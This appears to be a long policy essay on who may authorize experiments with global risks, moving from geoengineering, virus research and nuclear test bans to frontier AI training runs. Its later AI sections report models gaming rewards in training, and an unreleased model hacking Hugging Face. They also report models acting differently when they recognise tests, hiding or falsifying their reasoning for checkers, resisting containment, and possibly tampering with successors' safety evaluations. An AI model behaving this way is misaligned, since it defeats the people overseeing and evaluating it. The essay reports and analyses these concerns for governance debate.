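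Epstein points out that, without legislation, executive branch policies cannot bind research that private organisations fund and carry out. Most academic virologists depend on public grants, so the threat of losing them is effective. That threat has much less effect on drug companies, or on the companies that fund the largest AI training runs with investors' money.

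## What makes a collective decision legitimate without unanimous consent

At most, the American government could accept the risk of a bird flu experiment on behalf of Americans. Accepting it for everyone would require an institution with the right to decide for the whole world, and Morrow and colleagues tried to describe such an institution for climate experiments. Their principles require the global public's consent. Researchers must also respect people's basic rights, keep the risks low relative to the expected benefits, and distribute both fairly. An experiment must not last longer, cover a larger area or change the climate more than is needed to test its hypotheses.

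A competent panel could judge whether an experiment is fair and no larger than necessary, but it could not supply the public's consent. The argument for how an institution might do so runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers need the consent, in some appropriate form, of the people they experiment on.
2. Nobody can take part in a large climate experiment unless everybody does, so people can't each decide for themselves.
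3. When people have to decide something together, a body with the right to decide for them may do so even if some of them disagree.
4. Approval from such a body can therefore do for a climate experiment what consent does for a drug trial.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Democratic governments conscript soldiers, raise taxes and restrict technologies even when many citizens object, and few people conclude that these governments need unanimous consent to act. Morrow and colleagues quote the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who wrote that politics seems to be about "how to get along when consent is lacking".

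Replacing individual consent with institutional approval gives up the personal acceptance of risk that a patient's signature records. Somebody entitled to decide accepts the risk on everyone's behalf, and a person who voted against the experiment still hasn't consented to it. If the argument for this substitution works, she can complain that the decision was mistaken, but not that the people who made it had no right to.

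A legitimate institution can make an illegitimate decision. A parliament might vote with too few members present, or follow the correct procedure but strip an ethnic minority of its rights. By the same reasoning, a world body could not legitimately approve an experiment it expected to ruin one region's harvests.

The argument excludes small field tests, so it would not have required anyone to seek the world's approval for the Harvard balloon. Morrow and colleagues also excluded using the technology to offset global warming, which they thought might need stricter conditions.

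### The Buchanan–Keohane standard

Morrow and colleagues decided which institutions qualify by using a standard from *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006). The standard was meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for countries but aren't governments. A legitimate body has the right to make rules and penalize violations. The people under those rules must also have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on liking each one. Someone who has promised to follow a club's rules has such a reason, even for a rule she thinks is silly.

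Buchanan and Keohane rejected three simpler tests of legitimacy. The first is the consent of all states. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no right to speak for them, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. The second, the consent of democratic states, is better, but a weak democracy can hardly refuse to join a body that controls its trade, voters lose track of officials who are several steps removed from them, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. The third is global democracy, with an equal say for everyone. They thought this was out of reach because there is no worldwide public that regularly debates common questions, and no agreement that there should be a world government.

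Their own standard combines several conditions. Suppose that forty countries set up a board to approve or refuse large climate experiments:

- Democratic states would have to go on consenting to the board after they had created it.
- The board would have to be minimally acceptable morally, which means that it must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the right to subsistence.
- It would need integrity. If it promised to halt any test that disrupted the rains and then made an exception for its largest funder, it would fail.
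- It would have to bring more benefit than the feasible alternatives, including having no board at all.
- It would have to be transparent, and accountable to the people its decisions affect.

Morrow and colleagues treat the consent of democratic states as necessary for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane hold only a strong presumption that it is necessary, because a democracy fighting an unjust war can't discredit a body meant to restrain such wars just by objecting to it. They treat the moral, integrity and benefit conditions as matters of degree. An institution that lacks integrity might still deserve support if it protects people's basic rights and every alternative is worse.

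Accountability isn't enough for legitimacy, because it also matters whom an institution answers to. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Outsiders therefore need to be able to challenge both the standards officials are judged by and the choice of who judges them. To do that, they need information in a form they can use. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can't tell what is wrong but has good reason to suspect that something is.

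Morrow and colleagues considered public accountability the most important part of legitimacy. They wrote that even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to create a board of benevolent experts, the board would not be legitimate unless the global public could monitor it and punish its failures.

### Adding the large undemocratic states

Morrow and colleagues added their own condition, that an institution should have the consent of at least the larger undemocratic states, or those of them that were "less illegitimate". They were reluctant to call an institution legitimate without this consent because a climate experiment would also affect the many people who live in countries that are not democracies. They named China and, arguably, Russia as major states that were not democratic in the relevant sense.

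This fits awkwardly with the borrowed standard. If a government has no right to speak for its people, it can't pass on that right by consenting. The condition makes more sense as a safeguard. China's rulers have their own reasons to refuse an experiment that endangers Chinese harvests, and leaving them out would leave about a sixth of humanity with no government to object for them. A board without China would also be unlikely to stop a Chinese experiment. But a government can refuse for reasons unrelated to its people's safety, such as to win a trade concession. Its agreement gives its citizens some protection but is weak evidence of what they want.

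### No right to opt out

*Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) argues that democracy has never included a right to opt out of collective decisions. It responds to some critics' claim that solar geoengineering can't be democratic because no community can opt out once it begins. If a country bans a cheap but dirty manufacturing process, for example, the factory owners lose money, but if they could opt out, the pollution would continue. A general right to opt out would give each person a veto over most public policy and let people enjoy a policy's benefits while leaving others to pay for it. The paper quotes Rousseau, who held that only the founding agreement of a state needs everyone's consent, and that living in the country afterward counts as consent to its laws.

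Some scholars accept that a democracy must not violate fundamental rights, but doubt that solar geoengineering would do so more than taxation, conscription or the compulsory purchase of land. The comparison with conscription is limited, because many democracies excuse conscientious objectors from fighting, while no government could excuse anyone from a change in the atmosphere.

The reply is right about democracies, but it assumes that a democratic decision has taken place. The world has never made a founding agreement of Rousseau's kind, and someone who dislikes its decisions can't leave, any more than Hume's passenger could leave the ship. Horton and colleagues partly recognise this. They describe a state that acted against other countries' wishes as a threat to democracy, and they cite Buchanan and Keohane on how international bodies might reflect democratic values. The reply would therefore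 help a properly constituted board answer a dissenter, but not a research team or a single government that had acted without such a board.

### Coordination and domination

In *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice*, Francis and Lenzi (2026) start from the purpose of judging an institution legitimate, which is to help coordinate support for it. Countries may all agree that they need a body to oversee research on solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, and still disagree about which one. Judging a body's legitimacy helps them coordinate by comparing the benefits of giving it power with the risks. This view, which comes from Buchanan's later work, makes unanimous consent less important because people can have good reason to support a body they would not have chosen.

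Francis and Lenzi also ask more of such a body than Buchanan and Keohane did. Because research into cooling the planet is part of the world's response to climate change, they think it should treat long-ignored groups as equals, including in deciding which questions to study. They prefer to involve people in a whole research programme. Australia's programme to protect the Great Barrier Reef, which includes research on brightening clouds, recognises specific rights for more than seventy groups of traditional owners. Harvard, by contrast, had only a finished plan for the Sámi to accept or reject. Francis and Lenzi would still give no group a veto, because the programme has to balance competing interests.

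Judging institutions by how well they coordinate support favors powerful countries, because their support counts most. A board that suited the United States, China and the European Union could work smoothly while poorer countries merely put up with it. The requirement to respect human rights rules out the worst results, but much unfairness could remain.

That worry is central to republican political theory, which holds that people are dominated when somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. If a country learned how to shift the monsoon, its neighbours would have to take this into account in every negotiation, even if it had never released any particles. On this view, both computer modelling and outdoor tests need oversight, and publishing the results helps only those countries that could afford to use them. Scientists' self-restraint, however sincere,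 is not enough either, because the people in their power would still depend on their goodwill.

The concern about giving some people power over others explains why a harmless balloon could alarm people better than any estimate of direct risk does. But satellites and vaccine factories also give their owners power over others, and few people think that research on them needs the world's permission. The remedies are also difficult. Giving every country the same ability to alter the climate would remove one country's advantage but let more countries act alone. Making whoever holds the power accountable to everyone would require something like the global institution that is missing. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith considers a legitimate global regime the ideal but doubts that one will develop.

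### Public engagement

*Toward Legitimate Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research* (Jinnah, Nicholson and Flegal 2019) argues that public engagement is necessary but not sufficient for legitimate oversight. It lists three common reasons for engagement: it may reduce resistance, people whom the research might affect have a right to a say, and outsiders notice things that experts miss. If reducing resistance is the only aim, the organisers can hold meetings, change nothing and claim public support. The paper therefore insists that the process must be able to close off some or all of the research.

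One proposal was for states such as California or New York to set up advisory commissions, since no American federal policy existed. It defines political legitimacy as stakeholders' acceptance of an institution and willingness to defer to it. This is closer to perceived authority than to actual authority. Like the Cambridge review board, a Californian commission could earn that acceptance at home and still have no right to approve an experiment that changed the weather in Bangladesh.

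Frumhoff and Stephens (2018), in *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise*, also say that a review must be free to reject the research, and they want developing countries to take a leading part in it. They draw on a dispute from the late 1990s, when mostly American conservation groups and scientists wanted rich countries to earn carbon credits by paying to slow deforestation in poor ones. Tropical deforestation then caused about a fifth of the carbon emissions from human activity, so the case was strong in principle, but governments left the idea out of the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme. In 2005 Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed something similar themselves, and it eventually became part of UN climate policy. The details had also changed, so this doesn't prove that the choice of proposer was decisive, but it does suggest that people may accept a proposal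 from their own government that they would distrust if it came from foreign experts.

### What states have agreed to forbid

States have agreed several times to forbid some dangerous experiments, but no group of states has ever set up a body to permit such experiments on behalf of the world.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eight years of talks among several powers had failed to produce a ban before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote this one in ten days in Moscow. More than a hundred countries signed it that year. It left out underground tests, partly because monitors could not easily distinguish them from earthquakes. France and China never signed, so the treaty didn't bind them, and Australia and New Zealand therefore had to take France to court over its tests in the Pacific.

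A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several never have, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out nuclear tests between 1997 and 2017. The end of the Cold War explains much of the decline in testing, though France and China said they held their last tests so that they would not need more after signing the treaty.

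Morrow and colleagues describe these treaties as a refusal to take part in certain experiments. Signing one doesn't mean consenting to the tests it still allows, and they think a climate experiment left legal by a similar treaty would still be done on people without their consent. They nevertheless see a treaty that forbids the worst experiments as a realistic second best, because the more ambitious alternative failed. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international agency that would control uranium, own the plants that made bomb material, license peaceful uses and have a monopoly on research into nuclear explosives. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that the agency would serve American policy while the United States kept its bombs. States may not accept a body with enough power to authorize experiments.

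For geoengineering, the nearest equivalent is a 2010 decision by the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Nearly every country belongs to the convention, though the United States has never ratified it. The decision asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. It exempts small studies in controlled settings that are needed to gather specific data and whose effects have been assessed beforehand. EnviroNews Nigeria calls the decision a de facto moratorium and reports that the parties reaffirmed it in 2016. According to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), they did so again by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to implement it.

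Calling the 2010 decision a "moratorium" overstates it, because the text only invites governments to consider its guidance. Old Massett's company put iron into the Pacific in 2012 even though Canada was a party to the convention and the parties had adopted a similar decision specifically about ocean fertilization in 2008. Still, as a statement of what most of the world's governments want, the 2010 decision has a much broader basis than anything that stopped the Harvard balloon.

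### The four precedents side by side

Nobody in the four main precedents had the backing of so many states.

| | Harvard balloon test | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Swedish Space Corporation, in agreement with Harvard | Eleven biologists called for the pause; participants at Asilomar replaced it with rules | The scientists who signed the warnings, then some funders | The White House and the US health department |
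| Who got a hearing | The Sámi Council and environmental groups, by letter | Mostly molecular biologists; in Cambridge, residents as well | Mostly scientists, with some ethicists, funders and officials | Scientists and outside experts; in 2014–17, also members of the public who sent comments |
| What stopped | One test flight | Some gene-splicing experiments | As far as anyone knows, work aimed at making mirror bacteria | Federal money for some virus experiments, and since 2026 for a much wider class |
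| Whom it bound | One company at one launch site | Nobody by law, though laboratories complied; later, NIH grant holders and everyone in Cambridge | The signatories, as a matter of honour; since July 2026, recipients of US federal money | Recipients of US federal money, including some abroad |
| How it ended | Harvard gave up the project in 2024 without a flight | After seven months, with safety rules | It continues | The 2014 pause gave way to case-by-case review in 2017; the 2025 suspension led to the 2026 ban |
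| Did anyone give permission for the wider public? | No | No; Cambridge decided only for its own residents | No, and nobody has asked for it | No; the government could speak only for Americans |

Of the bodies in the table, Cambridge's council and its review board came closest to meeting the Buchanan–Keohane standard, though only for one city.

### Does stopping take less authority than permitting?

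In each case somebody stopped work without having to show a right to decide for the world. One defence is that refusal usually leaves open the option of going ahead later. If the Swedish company was wrong to cancel the flight, Harvard could have flown the balloon later, but a laboratory that misjudges a virus cannot undo its escape. Even without an accident, permission can narrow later choices. McKinnon warns in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that solar geoengineering research could lock people into using the technology, which might endanger future generations.

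*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows statistically that when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, they will act too often. Suppose ten laboratories consider the same harmful experiment, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent.

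But the same calculation applies to vetoes. If ten authorities can each veto a valuable experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65 per cent. The argument therefore supports deciding together, and favours refusal only where a mistaken experiment would do more damage than a mistaken veto. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

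A mistaken veto can do great damage. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives the example of gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. A gene drive in mosquitoes might eliminate malaria faster and more cheaply than anything else, but the mosquitoes would cross borders, so waiting for every affected country to consent could take years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a year's delay had only a one-in-ten chance of causing that many deaths, the expected toll would be 60,000. That is more than seven times the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and nobody has suggested that a gene drive is anywhere near that dangerous. An average is a poor guide to a risk of extinction, as Hansson's point about single events implies, but the example shows that waiting can also lead to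 many deaths.

Frumhoff and Stephens report a similar argument from David Keith, who believes solar geoengineering research could most help vulnerable people who can't afford to move or adapt. They answer that those people may weigh the dangers differently. *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the ‘Global Poor’* adds that a possible benefit to the poor doesn't settle who should govern the research. Both replies are fair, but they apply equally to opponents who want to stop the research for poor people's sake. Morrow and colleagues note that if climate experiments turn out to be necessary, a body that forbade them will have done more harm than good and so failed its own test of legitimacy. People may not find this out until it is too late to run the experiments.

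Running an experiment can expose others to a new danger, while a scientist who declines to do the work, or a funder who declines to pay for it, only leaves an old danger in place. This is less true of a government that forbids everyone else to run the experiment. Forcibly keeping a lifeguard from a drowning man is worse than failing to swim out to him oneself. The people the experiment might have helped could reasonably ask what gives the government the right to forbid it.

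Banning other people's work requires authority over them, and the longer a ban lasts, the more it also needs a justification that the people waiting for the benefits could accept. A short halt is easier to defend if it states a condition for lifting it and assigns someone to check whether that condition has been met. The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted seven months, and the letter that proposed it also called for a meeting to decide what came next. The biodiversity decision has stood for sixteen years, but its parties have never said who would decide whether the scientific basis is adequate.

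## How frontier training runs are authorized today

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose a catastrophic or existential risk to humanity, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). It kept training new models, and no law required it to get permission first. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't need permission to train theirs either.

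### Whether training is itself the experiment

On one view, training carries only pathway risk, and the decision that needs approval is the release. A trained model is a file of numbers, which can't hurt anyone until somebody runs it, perhaps a criminal who wants help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives this view some support. The two products are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. One training run therefore led to two levels of risk, depending on what the company lets people do with the model.

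Models act before anyone releases them. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model learns tasks by trial and error, often running programs, and gets rewards for passing tests. It can learn to cheat if cheating scores better. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

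Companies also use new models in their own research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes how a model with wide access inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Keeping the model from the public would not prevent this. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model, which it called Model 2.

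Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computation, but not which abilities will come with the improvement. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap" in test scores. The company decided against a general release, but it had already trained the model by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

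Most new models have been closer to the ones before them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical tests. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* quotes the company as saying that Model 2 was "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, so they can test it and stop if they find something alarming. If progress comes in small steps, the last model is a reasonable guide to the next. But small steps can still add up to dangerous capabilities, and some steps are large, as Mythos Preview was.

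Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. These are opinions about all future AI, not estimates for any single run. Lipsitch and Fouchier, whose estimates for bird flu differed by a factor of millions, could use records of laboratory accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

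It is still fair to call the largest training runs experiments with global downside risk, because that requires only a chance of worldwide harm, and their developers say there is one. Most of the risk is pathway risk, but some is direct, because the model is already acting during reinforcement learning and inside the company. The bird flu experiments also carried both kinds of risk. On the evidence so far, a typical run probably adds only a little to the danger from the previous model. That is a good reason not to treat every run as an emergency, but it does little to justify letting the company alone decide which runs are typical.

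### Who approved Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and published a system card, a report on its tests of the model. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as low. Until the summer it had rated this risk "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains that the rating was raised after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

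The rating of Mythos 5.2 updated an argument from the August *Risk Report*, which goes roughly like this:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. Their known faults would do little harm on average.
3. A severe fault that affects everything they do, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Undetected faults that appear only in certain situations would also do little harm on average.
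5. If a fault did begin to lead to a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

Most of these steps depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a result from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, evidence from inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. Someone relying on the rating needs to know how much the model's behaviour changed and in which direction, but, as cheema notes, Anthropic gave little indication of either.

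Anthropic's own staff made the assessment. They had run most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 themselves, although outside evaluators' results contributed to the decision to launch it. Outsiders tested Mythos 5.2 too, among them METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some reviewers have had good access. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a company risk report from February 2026, the reviewers saw passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR could publish that criticism, but it had no power to stop anything. (The August *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude itself, which is hardly independent.)

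Another possible check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not yet requested a review, according to The Next Web's article discussing the August report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

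The people who could have refused to release Mythos 5.2 were mainly Anthropic's executives. A 2025 version of the company's policy gave the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether its safeguards were adequate. The board could overrule or replace the chief executive, and the Trust has a say in who sits on the board. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, might have refused to provide it. That would have been a veto like the farmer's in the balloon example, because neither company claims to decide for the people at risk.

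Critics outside the company can disagree with parts of its assessment, but only after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was low but objected to the system card's decision about AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for this is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and AI is plausibly a main cause. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times the computation, a year at twice that rate is equivalent to using 81 times (9 × 9). METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold was met, but it was close enough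 to deserve a fuller answer.

The system card stated that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Even so, the more worrying statement appeared in a document for investors. They can sue if a prospectus misleads them, but people who bear the risk without owning shares, such as a fisherman in Bangladesh, can't.

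Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to tighter security, more monitoring of its own AI development and an outside review of its risk reports, but does not require it to stop training. The company can also change the thresholds. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, according to The Next Web. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August Anthropic conceded that its models might significantly help people make such weapons, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better test of danger, but the company bound by the rule rewrote it, much as the agency that funded the Wuhan experiments decided whether anyone else should review them.

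Mythos 5.2 already existed when Anthropic rated it, so none of these assessments was a decision about whether to train it. Anthropic promises to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the risks, and it holds a review before staff begin using a new model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leave the decision to the company. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

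### Employees' fears about unreleased models

The people who work on a training run are the best placed to see its risks. In November 2026 Mills, a reporter for Axios, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people checking.

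Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or discussed whether to keep the strongest ones for internal use. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the idea that the danger begins with release: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic was prepared to slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

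Mills reports a debate among people with direct knowledge of the models, and neither company denied in its reply that the models were hard to control. But anonymous sources who choose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of two companies with thousands of employees, and outsiders can't check what they saw. The recombinant DNA pause also grew out of one insider's worry, which Robert Pollack raised in a 1971 telephone call to Paul Berg. Berg could postpone his experiment without asking anyone, whereas if an employee at an AI company objects, resigns or talks to a journalist, the training run will probably continue.

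The delay that Anthropic described shows that a company can restrain itself, and that the company decides how long the restraint lasts. The public learned about the delay from a spokesperson's reply to a news story and was not told which model it concerned.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, three laws deal directly with the largest general-purpose models in Europe and the United States. All three require developers to disclose information or assess risks, but none requires them to get permission before they start training.

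| | Before or during training | At release | After release | Permission needed to train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce serious risks | Have tested the model and documented the results | Report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Publish a report on the model | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
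| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework | Publish a report on the model | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating training itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computation in advance, the Commission may hear about a run before it begins, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The developer must also assess and reduce risks from both the model's development and its use.

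The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale, so it is doubtful how far the Act applies to a model like Model 2, which Anthropic, an American company, used only internally.

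California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with internal use more directly than the European law does. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, usually every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state may learn of a danger without the public knowing.

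SB 53 also makes a company's voluntary promises partly binding. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, and the company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth a trillion dollars. A $1 million penalty is small for a company that size, though a finding that it had broken its safety commitments might do it more harm.

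New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The bill legislators first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that prohibition when they amended the Act. Even the original version would have applied to release rather than training, and the developer would have judged first whether a risk was unreasonable.

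Congress has passed no general law on frontier training. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has since considered several proposals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because it would have overridden so much state law.

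The federal government can still stop a model by using laws written for other purposes. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after an American export-control directive. By September Anthropic was releasing their successors. The episode shows that the government can act quickly when it wants to, but it acted after the models were trained and on sale. Export controls are meant to protect American security and foreign policy, not to determine what risk the rest of the world would accept.

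China is the main example of a government that requires something like permission. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Officials pay close attention to political content. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so the training run itself doesn't need government approval.

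A duty to notify is still useful because a regulator that knows about a run can ask questions, and an incident report can prevent another accident. But a developer that files every form on time has usually complied with the law, even if the regulator objects to what it reads. The regulator's silence doesn't authorize the run either, just as the Ninth Circuit's ruling didn't authorize the Large Hadron Collider.

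### What people tell pollsters

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published poll results under the heading "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". AP-NORC recruits from a random sample of American households, so its results should represent American adults fairly well. But some people who think AI is developing too fast may want a ban on larger training runs, while others may only want their employer to wait a year.

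In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The medians across countries were 34 per cent more concerned, 16 per cent more excited and 42 per cent equally both. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. The question was about AI in daily life, and some respondents may never have thought about training runs.

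Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The largest training runs take place mainly in the United States and China.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This comes closer to the question of who should decide, although it too was about products. The wording of such surveys matters a great deal. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should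 never be developed. The institute combined two answers to get this figure, so it includes both people who would accept such a system under strict conditions and people who would never accept it.

Even if a careful worldwide poll found that 70 per cent of adults supported the next training run, those adults would not have consented to it. Most respondents would not know what the company planned or what the risks were, and they would have had only a few seconds to think about it. The other 30 per cent would have refused, as far as a poll allows anyone to refuse. The result also wouldn't authorize the run, because the polling firm chose the question, has no right to decide for anyone, and doesn't answer to the public for the result. For the same reasons, a poll in which most people said development was too fast would not be a veto.

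Polls are better as evidence. The existing surveys begin to fill the gap in public opinion research that Kent complained about, and they make it hard for a company to claim that the public is content with the current course. A legislature deciding on a law ought to know about them, and would then have to hear arguments, settle on particular rules and face the voters.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

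AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so no agency can stop a training run by cancelling a grant, as the American government did with some virus experiments. Shareholders could withhold their money, but they bought shares partly because they expect the next model to earn more. Harvard also paid for its balloon project without public money, but it had a reputation to protect and little to gain from one flight. An AI company has a reputation too and may lose customers if its model does serious harm, but it may also lose them if a competitor's model is better.

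Only a handful of companies can afford a training run at the frontier, because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Their heads could all meet in one room, which would have been impossible for everyone who mattered in gene splicing in 1974, and thousands of laboratories could do that work soon after Asilomar. In principle, the small number of AI companies makes an agreement easier to reach and to check.

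Those companies are rivals, however. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever others did. It gave up that commitment in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is reasonable if the company that keeps going is more careful than the ones that would replace it. But every company can believe that about itself, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. Anthropic partly answers this objection by promising to meet its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, but that requires someone to establish what the competitors are doing. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria didn't have this problem, because hardly anyone stood to profit from making them.

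The expected benefits are also larger and closer than in most of the earlier cases. In its first annual report on its public benefits, Anthropic (2026) says Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security specialists used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The company also says an unreleased version helped one of its mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for over 150 years. A long halt would hurt people who need better medicines or safer software. However, these are the company's own examples from existing models, and they don't show how much the next run would add or whether its benefits would reach the people who bear the risk.

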